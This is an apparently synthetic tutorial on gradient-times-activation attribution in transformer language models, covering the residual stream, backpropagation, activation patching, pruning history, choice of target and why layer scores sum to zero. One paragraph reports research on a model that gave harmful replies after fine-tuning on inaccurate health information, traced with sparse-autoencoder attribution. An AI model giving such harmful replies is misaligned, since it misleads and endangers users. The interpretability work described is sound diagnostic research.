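# Gradient-times-activation attribution of a predicted token to a model's layers, and its relation to influence functions

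## Predictions, layers and gradients in a language model

Gradient-times-activation attribution estimates how much each internal part of a language model contributed to a token the model predicted. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. As the network computes these probabilities, each part produces numbers called its activation. The method multiplies a part's activation by a gradient, which measures how fast the model's raw score for the predicted token would change if that activation changed. Influence functions, which come from classical statistics, apply a similar idea to training data. They estimate how a trained model would differ if one training example had carried slightly more or less weight. Both methods use derivatives in place of experiments that would take too much computation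 to run.

### From prompt to next token

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". A transformer, the standard design for language models, first looks up each token of the prompt in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token of the vocabulary. The model then keeps one vector for each position in the prompt, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running sum, which at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that does no processing of its own. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and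 a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

Each layer adds to the stream twice, first through attention and then through a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, multiplies the stream vector $x_j$ at each of those positions by a learned matrix $W_{OV}$, and adds up the weighted results:

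$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights depend on the stream vectors, and for each $i$ they sum to one. Only heads move information from one position to another. For the model to predict "Rome" after "in", some head has to move what earlier layers computed at "Colosseum" to the position of "in".

The MLP treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by another matrix. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. Each neuron $u$ has a fixed output vector $w_u$, so the MLP's output is $\sum_u n_u w_u$, where $n_u$ is the neuron's activation on this prompt. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

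Attention heads and MLPs receive a normalised version of the stream. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift, though many recent models skip the subtraction. The stream is normalised once more after the top layer. In GPT-2, as *VISIT* (2023) describes it, the normalised vector at the last position is then multiplied by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token of the vocabulary. Only the last position matters at this point, because attention runs only backwards and no other position has access to the whole prompt.

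A token's logit is the product of the normalised vector and the column for that token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore about 7.4 times as probable ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others, and researchers often study the difference between two logits, such as "Rome" minus "Paris". The target logit is the logit of the token whose prediction they want to explain.

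Since the final stream vector is a sum, the target logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out, leaving the final normalisation aside, as

$$\text{logit}_w = x^0 U_w + \sum_{l} \text{Attn}^l\, U_w + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}^l\, U_w$$

where $x^0$ is the embedding of the last token, $U_w$ is the unembedding column for token $w$, and $\text{Attn}^l$ and $\text{MLP}^l$ are what layer $l$ adds at the last position. (Normalisation spoils the sum only through its division. If one treats the standard deviation as a constant, the final step is linear apart from a fixed shift.) It is tempting to stop here and take each term as that layer's contribution. But the output of the MLP in layer 5 also enters every layer from 6 onwards and alters what those layers compute, and the term $\text{MLP}^5 U_w$ leaves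 all of that out. Nor does the sum contain anything that a layer wrote at an earlier position, such as "Colosseum", even if the prediction depends on it.

### Gradients and the backward pass

A derivative measures how fast one quantity changes with another, and the gradient of a function is the list of its derivatives with respect to all its inputs. The function $f(x, y) = x^2 y$, an example from the University of Edinburgh's *Backpropagation of Derivatives*, has the value 18 at $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $2xy = 12$. Raising $x$ by 0.01 should therefore raise $f$ by about 0.12, and the true increase is 0.1202. Raising $x$ by 1 should add 12, but it adds 14. Estimates from a derivative are accurate for small changes and less accurate for large ones, and this error causes much of the trouble with gradient-based attribution.

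Computers obtain gradients by splitting a calculation into elementary steps and applying the chain rule to each. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, work through

$$y = \ln(x_1) + x_1 x_2 - \sin(x_2)$$

at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. The forward pass computes and stores the three intermediate values $v_1 = \ln 2 = 0.693$, $v_2 = 2 \times 5 = 10$ and $v_3 = \sin 5 = -0.959$, and combines them into $y = 11.652$. The backward pass starts at the output and works towards the inputs. The derivative of $y$ is 1 with respect to $v_1$, 1 with respect to $v_2$, and −1 with respect to $v_3$. Now $x_1$ affects $y$ along two routes, through the logarithm and through the product, and the chain rule adds them: $1 \times \tfrac12 + 1 \times 5 = 5.5$. For $x_2$ the routes are the product and the sine, which give $1 \times 2 - \cos 5 \approx 1.72$.

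One sweep gives the derivatives with respect to both inputs, as well as those with respect to $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, which it computes along the way. In a transformer, the activations are the intermediate values, so a single backward pass from the target logit gives its derivative with respect to every head's output, every neuron and every stream vector, at every position. The chain rule adds up all paths from an activation to the logit, so the gradient at layer 5 includes the indirect effect through layers 6 and above, which the sum of logit terms leaves out.

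The alternative is to work forwards, following the effect of one input at a time, which takes as many passes as there are inputs. Baydin and colleagues say the backward method typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it often takes four to five times as much. Either way, the factor does not grow with the number of derivatives. The backward method does need more memory, since the computer has to keep the values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Each backward pass also handles only one output number, so explaining the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" separately takes two passes. Explaining their difference takes one, because the difference is a single number.

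Training computes derivatives in the same way, but it takes them of the model's error on training text with respect to the parameters, which are the learned entries of the model's matrices. Attribution to internal parts holds the parameters fixed and takes derivatives with respect to the activations on one prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, calls this the unusual step in the method. Influence functions, like training, use derivatives with respect to the parameters.

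### Testing a component by intervention

A component is any internal part that a researcher chooses to score, such as a whole layer's output, an attention head or a single neuron, usually at one token position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, and the choice of nodes determines how detailed the explanation is.

Neurons make poor nodes because a single neuron rarely has a meaning people can identify. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The weights in this sum are the SAE latents, written $f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). There are far more latents than $x$ has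 dimensions, and most are zero on any given token. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) uses 64 times as many latents as dimensions and keeps whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct as a separate error term.

The direct way to test whether a component matters is to change its activation and see how the output changes. In ablation, the researcher replaces the activation with zero, or with its average over many prompts, runs the rest of the model, and measures how far the target logit moves. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero is not a special value for an activation. An activation can encode several things at once. On the Colosseum prompt, it might encode that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact about a location, and which landmark it concerns. Both versions of ablation remove all of these together, so the researcher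 cannot tell from a drop in the logit for "Rome" which one was needed.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from another prompt, so it tests only for information that differs between the two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. Later layers compute their outputs from the altered residual stream. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source would instead locate the components that represent the language.

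The direction of the swap affects which components it finds. Suppose, in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, that component C works only if A and B both supply the right input. Noising, which spoils one component in an otherwise intact run, finds all three, because spoiling any of them breaks the behaviour. Denoising, which restores one component in an otherwise spoiled run, finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other input wrong. If C needs only one of the two inputs, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over part of the work when a researcher disables the head that normally does it, and they cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70 percent of the lost effect. So even a direct intervention can understate what a component does in the unmodified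 model.

Each such test needs its own forward pass, at least through the layers after the change. Patching a thousand components in one run gives only their combined effect on the logit, not their individual effects.

### Tokens, components and training examples

"Why did the model predict Rome?" can mean which words of the prompt mattered (presumably "Colosseum" more than "The"), which components of the model mattered, or which training examples mattered, such as a page about Roman monuments. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these feature, component and data attribution, and observe that three research communities have worked on them mostly in isolation while using much the same techniques.

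To measure how a token or a component affects a prediction, we can delete the token, or ablate or patch the component, and run the model again. To measure the effect of a training example, we can remove it and train the model again, which takes far more computation. Gradient-based methods can estimate all three effects with less computation. Gradient-times-activation scores do this for components, and influence functions do it for training examples.

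Attribution methods can give different answers to the same question. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, asked which input words led GPT-2 to prefer "has" to "have" in a sentence whose subject was "report". Their method, which follows each word's contributions to the two logits through the layers, identified "report". Two gradient-based methods and a word-deletion method did not, and they also gave different results from one another.

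### The cost of testing everything

Patching a handful of layers takes so little compute that no estimate is needed, but patching finer components takes many more forward passes. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 dimensions, which gives 1,200 attention heads and 307,200 neurons by Nanda's formulas. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes, and patching every neuron takes about 31 million. The gradient-based estimate of the same patches needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the estimate takes the equivalent of four forward passes, about 30,000 times fewer than patching the heads alone.

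Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a tenth of a second per forward pass, testing them one by one would take more than eight years for a single pair of prompts. Researchers usually want an average over many pairs, which multiplies the time.

Gradient estimates save computation but are less accurate than patching. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that, in models with up to 32 billion parameters and tens of thousands of components per layer, the estimates can be far from the measured effects, and that checking every one would undo the saving. Kramár and colleagues instead rank all components by estimated effect and patch only the highest-ranked ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends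 the same approach for SAE latents, using large scores to choose a shortlist and then patching or ablating the latents on it. This catches components whose scores are too high, but it misses components that matter and score near zero, since they never make the shortlist.

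## How the gradient-times-activation score is computed

Let $h$ be a component's activation on one prompt, and let $z$ be the target logit. The component's gradient-times-activation score is the dot product of the activation with the gradient of the logit:

$$s = h \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h} = \sum_k h_k\, \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_k}$$

The sum runs over the entries of the vector $h$. For a neuron or an SAE latent, $h$ is a single number, so the sum has one term. The score is in logits. If an attention head scores 2 for "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt, setting the head's output to zero would lower the logit of "Rome" by an estimated 2. This estimate covers the head's total effect, including what later layers do with its output.

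### From the forward pass to a score

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the activation of every component of interest.
2. Choose one number at the output, usually the logit of the predicted token at the last position.
3. Run one backward pass from that number and keep the gradient with respect to each stored activation.
4. Multiply each activation by its gradient, entry by entry, and add up the products that belong to the same component.

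Training software normally discards the gradients of intermediate activations after using them, so step 3 needs a small addition to the code. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) score the tokens of a model's written reasoning so they can shorten it. They keep the gradients by attaching a hook to the output of every transformer block. Step 4 takes one line of PyTorch, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes for a closely related score.

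A toy model has two units, $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 0.5$, and the logit $z = 2h_1 + h_1h_2 = 6 + 1.5 = 7.5$. The gradient is $2 + h_2 = 2.5$ with respect to $h_1$ and $h_1 = 3$ with respect to $h_2$, so the scores are $3 \times 2.5 = 7.5$ and $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Each score equals the drop in the logit when its unit is set to zero, from 7.5 to 0 for $h_1$ and from 7.5 to 6 for $h_2$. The scores sum to 9, which is more than the logit, because the term $h_1h_2 = 1.5$ disappears when either unit is removed and so counts in full towards both scores.

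A positive score means the component pushes the target logit up, and a negative score means it pushes the logit down. The sign depends on both the gradient and the activation. For example, an activation of −3 with a gradient of −2 gives a score of +6, because the logit would fall if the activation rose towards zero.

In a model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, a layer's output gives 4,096 products at each position. Their sum is the layer's score at that position, and the sum over positions is its score for the whole prompt. All the heads of an attention layer write to the stream at the same point, so they share one gradient vector $g$, and the layer's score is exactly the sum of its heads' scores. A neuron $u$ with activation $n_u$ and output vector $w_u$ scores $n_u\,(w_u \cdot g)$, where $g$ is now the gradient at the MLP's output. These scores add up to the MLP's score, apart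 from the contribution of a constant bias vector if the layer has one. An SAE latent is scored the same way, with its dictionary vector in place of $w_u$.

The residual stream is also a possible component, but its score covers more than one layer's contribution. Zeroing the stream after layer 5 at the position of "Colosseum" removes the embedding and everything the first five layers added there, not just layer 5's output. Zhao and colleagues score stream vectors because they want to know how much a token matters, regardless of which layers contributed.

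Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, implements the score as `LayerGradientXActivation`. The user specifies a layer and a target, which for a language model is a pair of indices, one for the position and one for the token. Captum returns the products in an array of the same size as the layer's output, and the user then sums them. An option uses the layer's input instead of its output. In most transformer implementations, the module for a whole block outputs the updated residual stream, so a user who wants only what the block added has to specify its attention and MLP modules instead. The method is in regular use, for example in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026), which applies it to language models alongside five other methods.

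### Two derivations

A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the function from its current value along a straight line, predicts the logit $z(0)$ after zero ablation:

$$z(0) \approx z(h) + (0 - h) \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z(h) - z(0) \approx h \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h} = s$$

Readers unfamiliar with multivariable Taylor series can follow *An alternative intuition for attribution patching*, which derives the same kind of formula by multiplying slope by change for each entry and adding the results.

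Zhao and colleagues write out what the approximation drops. Their target is the log-probability of an answer, but for a logit the expression has the same form:

$$z(h) - z(0) = s - \tfrac12\, h^{\top} H(\xi)\, h$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the activation, and $\xi$ is some point on the line between $h$ and zero. The error is therefore at most half the squared length of $h$ times the strongest curvature along that line. This bound has little practical use, since computing the curvature would take far more computation than the ablation, but it explains why the error can be large when the activation is large.

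The other derivation needs no approximation. Put a gate on the component, a number $\gamma$ that multiplies its output and equals 1 in the unmodified model. By the chain rule,

$$\left.\frac{d\,z(\gamma h)}{d\gamma}\right|_{\gamma = 1} = h \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h} = s$$

The score is exactly the rate at which the logit changes as we adjust the gate. Closing the gate by 1 percent lowers the logit by about 1 percent of the score. Error enters only when we extrapolate to 100 percent and treat the score as the effect of removal. Step 4 sums the products because a single gate scales the whole vector, which gives the dot product. Using a separate gate for each entry would give the separate products.

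With gates, the toy logit becomes $6\gamma_1 + 1.5\gamma_1\gamma_2$. This is linear in each gate separately, which is why both scores exactly matched the effect of removal. The function $f(x, y) = x^2y$ from the previous section is quadratic in $x$, so the score for $x$ does not match. At $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, $x$ scores $3 \times 12 = 36$, but removing it only reduces $f$ from 18 to 0.

### Origins in pruning and saliency maps

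Gates of this kind were first used to make networks smaller. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) wanted to find the units that a trained network could do without. They argue that the size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor guide, since the effects of several large weights can cancel and the units that receive the signal may already be saturated. They instead define a unit's importance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this takes a pass through the training set for every unit, so they multiply each unit's activity by an "attentional strength" $\alpha$ and approximate the difference by $-\partial E/\partial\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$, where $E$ is the error. One backward pass gives the values for all units, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.

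One of Mozer and Smolensky's test networks had four inputs and needed only the first. The connection weights (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01) followed each input's correlation with the correct answer. The first input's measured relevance was 5.36, far above the others. Its estimated relevance was only 0.46, but the other three estimates were all within 0.03 of zero. The estimate was therefore good at identifying the input that mattered, even though it measured the size of the relevance poorly, and later work on much larger models has often found the same.

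Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, reached the product of gradient and activation through the Taylor expansion. They removed feature maps, which are the channels of an image network's layers, and used the absolute value of the score. Training drives the average gradient of the error towards zero, so signed scores for the error tend to cancel over the training data. An older pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage, treats the first-order term as zero for this reason and relies on second derivatives. Absolute values do not cancel, and Molchanov and colleagues could compute theirs 30 times faster than the second derivatives in their own implementation. (A target logit on a single prompt is not at a minimum that training has found, so there the signed score remains informative.)

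Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the gate to transformers. They put a mask variable on each attention head and differentiate the loss with respect to it, which gives the dot product of the head's output and its gradient. They take the absolute value for each example before averaging, and note that the result is equivalent to the Taylor criterion of Molchanov and colleagues. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could prune up to 20 percent of the heads of a translation model and 40 percent of those of BERT, an early language model, without noticeably hurting performance. Surprisingly, this order worked better than ranking the heads by the measured effect of ablating each one.

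These papers take derivatives with the gate at 1. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the model with its gates partly closed, so that each component's output is a mixture of its own value and its value on another prompt. It then uses the derivatives to learn which components to keep. The derivative with respect to each gate is again a gradient times an activation, but the activation is now measured as a difference from its value on the other prompt.

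Research on image classifiers arrived at the same product, computed at the input. Early saliency maps displayed the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) report that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values improves the maps substantially, and they identify the product as the Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. But they also found that gradient times input missed one of two DNA patterns that a network had been trained to recognise together. They point out that a unit that has switched off passes back no gradient, even when its being off matters to the output. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* defines the layer version as the analogue of this method for hidden layers and explains it with a linear model, in which a coefficient times its input is that input's whole contribution.

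### Logit, logit difference or log-probability

Any single number computed from the output can serve as the target, and the choice affects the ranking. The raw logit is the simplest option, but a component that adds 5 to every token's logit gets a score of 5 for "Rome" without changing any probability. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives GPT-2's raw target logit as around −100, an arbitrary offset that would carry over into the scores. It subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary from the target logit, which is close to what Shrikumar and colleagues proposed for networks that end in a softmax.

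The raw logit also misses indirect contributions. A head that lowers the logit of "Paris" without changing that of "Rome" makes "Rome" more probable but scores zero. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which describes a related method for attributing logits, acknowledges that stopping at the logit misses suppressive mechanisms. Using the difference between the "Rome" and "Paris" logits avoids both problems for that pair of tokens, but it hides any component that raises both logits equally, for example by encoding that a city should come next.

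Log-probability compares the target with the whole vocabulary. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial h} - \sum_v p_v\, \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h}$$

where $t$ is the target token and $v$ runs over all tokens, including $t$. A component's score is then its score for the target logit minus the probability-weighted average of its scores for every token's logit. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) collects the terms for a head's direct effect and finds that the target's unembedding vector enters with a factor of $1 - p_t$. This factor shrinks as the model becomes confident. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.99 and "Paris" has the remaining 0.01, every log-probability score is exactly 1 percent of the corresponding logit-difference score.

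On a single prompt, this shrinks all components by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. But in an average over many prompts, those on which the model was confident contribute very little. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) discusses this problem for attribution to training examples and shows that using the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, avoids it. The log-odds gradient is the log-probability gradient divided by $1 - p_t$, so it gives the same ranking on a single prompt and keeps confident prompts from contributing too little to the average.

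Mozer and Smolensky had found the same effect with squared error. They trained a network in which one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another handled the one exception. With an error that grows linearly, the two units had estimated relevances of 1.49 and 0.17. With squared error the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception's unit scored slightly higher. This happened because the network's error on the other 15 cases was already almost zero, and so was its gradient.

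*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranks the tokens of a prompt by their attribution scores and changes only the target. The rankings for the logit and the log-probability have a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical order. The paper reports a correlation of just 0.47 between the rankings for log-probability and probability. For plain gradient-times-activation scores on a single predicted token, these two rankings would be identical, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability times $p_t$, and multiplying all scores by one positive number cannot change their order. The disagreement presumably comes from some other part of the set-up, such as pooling several predictions or averaging gradients along a path.

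The results of direct interventions also depend on the target. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that activation patching on GPT-2 XL attributed more of the effect to the last token of a sentence's subject when the target was probability than when it was logit difference.

### What the score assumes

To read a score as the effect of removing a component, we have to assume that the logit changes almost linearly between the activation's actual value and zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, state this assumption in terms of the gradient, which must be nearly constant over the whole range. They give the example of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, where the assumption fails on the plateau because the gradient is almost zero there, but setting the activation to zero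 may change the output a great deal.

Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption on eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scaled one token's stream vector at one layer by $1 - \varepsilon$ and compared the fall in the answer's log-probability with $\varepsilon$ times the score. The median matched to within about 10 percent. But they had selected only cases where zeroing had a large effect, so the test leaves out components with a high score and little real effect. Their comparison of rankings is more informative. Of the 30 percent of tokens with the highest scores, 72 percent were also in the top 30 percent by exact zeroing, against 30 percent expected by chance.

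Zero must also be a sensible baseline for the activation. It is sensible for an SAE latent, where zero means that the feature is absent. For the output of a whole layer, zero means that the layer adds nothing to the residual stream, which probably never happened in training. Many researchers therefore measure the activation relative to an average or to its value on another prompt (discussed in a later section).

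Finally, each score describes the effect of changing one component while the rest of the model stays intact. The toy scores of 7.5 and 1.5 are correct for removing either unit alone, but removing both lowers the logit by 7.5, not 9. Scoring the two units as a single component doesn't fix this. With one gate $\gamma$ on both, the logit is $6\gamma + 1.5\gamma^2$, and its derivative at $\gamma = 1$ is still 9 because the interaction between the units produces the quadratic term.

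Michel and colleagues found a large gap of this sort in their translation model. When they removed one self-attention head at a time from the encoder, which reads the source sentence, only 8 of the 96 removals made a statistically significant difference, and half of those 8 improved the translations. But performance dropped sharply once they pruned much more than 20 percent of the model's heads together. A low score is thus a reason to think that the model can do without that component, but it is little evidence about whether the model can do without all the low-scoring components at once.

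### Single coordinates and whole layers

A layer's score does not depend on the coordinates we use to describe its output. Suppose we replace $h$ by $h' = Ah$ for some invertible matrix $A$. The gradient becomes $(A^{-1})^{\top} g$, and the two changes cancel:

$$(Ah) \cdot \big((A^{-1})^{\top} g\big) = h \cdot g$$

In terms of gates this is obvious, as a gate on the whole vector scales it by $\gamma$ in any coordinates.

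The scores of single coordinates do depend on the choice of coordinates. If we describe the toy activation by the sum $h_1 + h_2 = 3.5$ and the difference $h_1 - h_2 = 2.5$, the gradient is $(2.75, -0.25)$ and the scores are 9.625 and −0.625. The total is still 9, but the difference has a negative score, so it appears to count against the prediction.

This matters for the residual stream, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary. Leaving aside some details of normalisation, if we rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model's outputs would stay the same but the scores for each of the 4,096 entries would change. So a high score for entry 1,207 of a layer's output means very little. Neuron coordinates are not arbitrary in this way, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

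Anyone who sums Captum's products should take absolute values after summing, because taking them first makes the total depend on the coordinates. In the toy example, the absolute scores add up to 9 in the original coordinates and 10.25 in the new ones. Michel and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the absolute value of the whole dot product. The cancellation does not extend to shifts, so adding a constant vector to the activation changes the score by changing which value counts as zero.

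### The gradient alone and the activation alone

The gradient alone measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in a component, so it can be large for a component that did nothing on this prompt. If $h_2$ were 0 in the toy model, its score would be 0, but its gradient would still be 3, larger than the gradient of 2 for $h_1$. For SAE latents, Dupre la Tour and Mossing write that the gradient identifies those that could cause a given completion, while attribution identifies only those that were also active. They recommend the gradient for finding latents to steer a model with and attribution for finding what produced a completion. Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` setting switches between the two. Its documentation calls the gradient alone "local" attribution and the product "global".

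Zhao and colleagues compared their method of ranking tokens with one that uses the size of the gradient at a single layer. They used each ranking to shorten a model's written reasoning, then retrained the model on the shortened text. On school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell by 2.4 percent with their ranking and by 11.9 percent with the gradient ranking. Their ranking also combines several layers and a second kind of score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the gradient by the activation.

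*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that activation alone is not enough. The researchers zeroed ten SAE latents at every token while Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, answered reading-comprehension questions it had previously answered correctly. The model still gave the exact answer 92 percent of the time when they zeroed the ten most active latents, but 51 percent of the time when they zeroed the ten with the highest gradient-times-activation scores. Many of the most active latents evidently had little to do with the answer.

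Dupre la Tour and Mossing found something similar in a model that gave harmful replies after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They selected the 100 latents whose attribution differed most between harmful and harmless completions of the same prompts. This set contained more latents that could steer a model towards or away from harmful replies than the set of 100 whose activation differed most between the fine-tuned model and a harmless one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise computing attribution on completions sampled from the model, because the model may contain nothing that would have produced text from another source.

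## What the scores of all layers add up to

Gradient-times-activation scores do not in general add up to the logit, so a bar chart of them by layer does not show each layer's share of the logit, although it looks as if it does. In most current language models, the scores of the embedding and all the attention and MLP layers add up to almost exactly zero. This is because later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input, so their effects overlap, and because normalisation discards the overall length of the residual stream.

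### Overlapping effects

A small example model has a single token position, no normalisation and a residual stream of one number. The embedding is 2. Layer 1 adds a copy of its input, so it adds 2 and the stream becomes 4. Layer 2 adds half of its input, so it also adds 2 and the stream ends at 6. We take this final value as the logit.

Layer 2's output goes straight to the logit, so layer 2 scores 2. Raising layer 1's output by 1 raises the logit by 1.5, because layer 2 adds half of the increase, so layer 1 scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. The embedding feeds both layers and scores 6. The three scores sum to 11, although the logit is only 6. Each score is still correct. Because this model is linear, a part's score is exactly the amount by which the logit would fall if we removed that part. The sum is larger than the logit because the scores overlap. Half of layer 2's output comes from layer 1, so it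 counts towards both layers' scores, and the whole logit counts towards the embedding's score.

Scoring the residual stream gives different numbers again. The stream scores 6 after the embedding, 4 × 1.5 = 6 after layer 1, and 6 after layer 2, so subtracting one stream score from the next gives 0 for each layer instead of 3 and 2. In a deeper model, the score of the stream after layer 10 splits into one term for the embedding $x^0$ and one for each layer's output $o^l$:

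$$x^{10} \cdot g^{10} = x^0 \cdot g^{10} + \sum_{l=1}^{10} o^l \cdot g^{10}$$

Here $g^{10}$ is the gradient with respect to the stream after layer 10. Layer 3's score, $o^3 \cdot g^3$, uses the gradient after layer 3, so it includes the effect that layer 3's output has through layers 4 to 10, which the term $o^3 \cdot g^{10}$ leaves out.

### Conservation and Euler's theorem

Many attribution methods are designed to produce scores that sum to the output. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) call this property conservation in *XAI for Transformers*, and other researchers call it completeness or efficiency. A stricter version requires the total to stay the same as scores are propagated from each layer to the one below.

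Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions tells us when gradient-times-activation scores have this property. A function $f$ is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying all its inputs by any positive number $c$ multiplies its value by $c^k$, so that $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x)$$

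The left side is the sum of the scores. It equals the output if the degree is 1, as in a linear function without a constant term or a bias-free network of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). With degree 2 the scores sum to twice the output, and with degree 0 they sum to zero. The previous section's toy logit, $2h_1 + h_1h_2 = 6 + 1.5$, mixes degrees 1 and 2, so its scores summed to $6 + 2 \times 1.5 = 9$. A constant bias has degree 0, so it adds nothing to the sum unless we count the bias as a component too.

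For layers that feed into one another, it is easier to use gates. Each score is the derivative of the logit with respect to one gate, so by the chain rule the sum of all the scores is the rate at which the logit changes when we turn all the gates together. In the one-number model, setting every gate to $\gamma$ gives a logit of

$$2\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \gamma^3$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is 6, and its derivative is $2 + 6 + 3 = 11$. The exponents count the gates along each path to the output. Two of the six logits come straight from the embedding, three also pass through one layer, and one passes through both. The sum of the scores counts each logit once for every component on its path, so in a deep network without normalisation, long paths would dominate the total.

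### Why the total is zero in a normalised transformer

In the pre-norm transformer from the first section, now the usual design for language models, every attention and MLP layer reads a normalised copy of the stream. Suppose we put a gate on the embedding and on every attention and MLP output, at every position, and set all the gates to $\gamma$.

1. The embeddings become $\gamma$ times as long. The first attention layer normalises them, which removes the factor, so it computes the same output as before. Its gate then multiplies that output by $\gamma$.
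2. The stream is now $\gamma$ times its original value at every position. The first MLP normalises it, computes its original output, and its gate multiplies this by $\gamma$. The same happens in every later layer.
3. The final stream is $\gamma$ times its original value, and the final normalisation removes the factor. All the logits are unchanged.

Turning all the gates together therefore has no effect on the logit, its derivative is zero, and

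$$\sum_{\text{positions}} \; \sum_{\text{components}} h \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h} = 0$$

where $h$ runs over the embeddings and all the attention and MLP outputs. The result also holds if the target is a logit difference or a log-probability, since no logit changes. Biases inside the layers do not affect it, because each gate multiplies the layer's whole output. Normalisation layers do add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and this makes the total differ slightly from zero. The sum also has to treat attention and MLP outputs as separate components. If we score each block as a single unit, we leave out the effect that its attention output has through its own MLP, and the total is generally not zero.

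The same argument works from any depth, with the stream at that depth in place of the embedding. For example, summed over positions, the score of the stream after layer 10 is the negative of the total score of all later layers.

If a layer scores 2, the other layers and the embedding must together score −2, whatever the logit is. So a score of 2 can't be read as 20 percent of a logit of 10.

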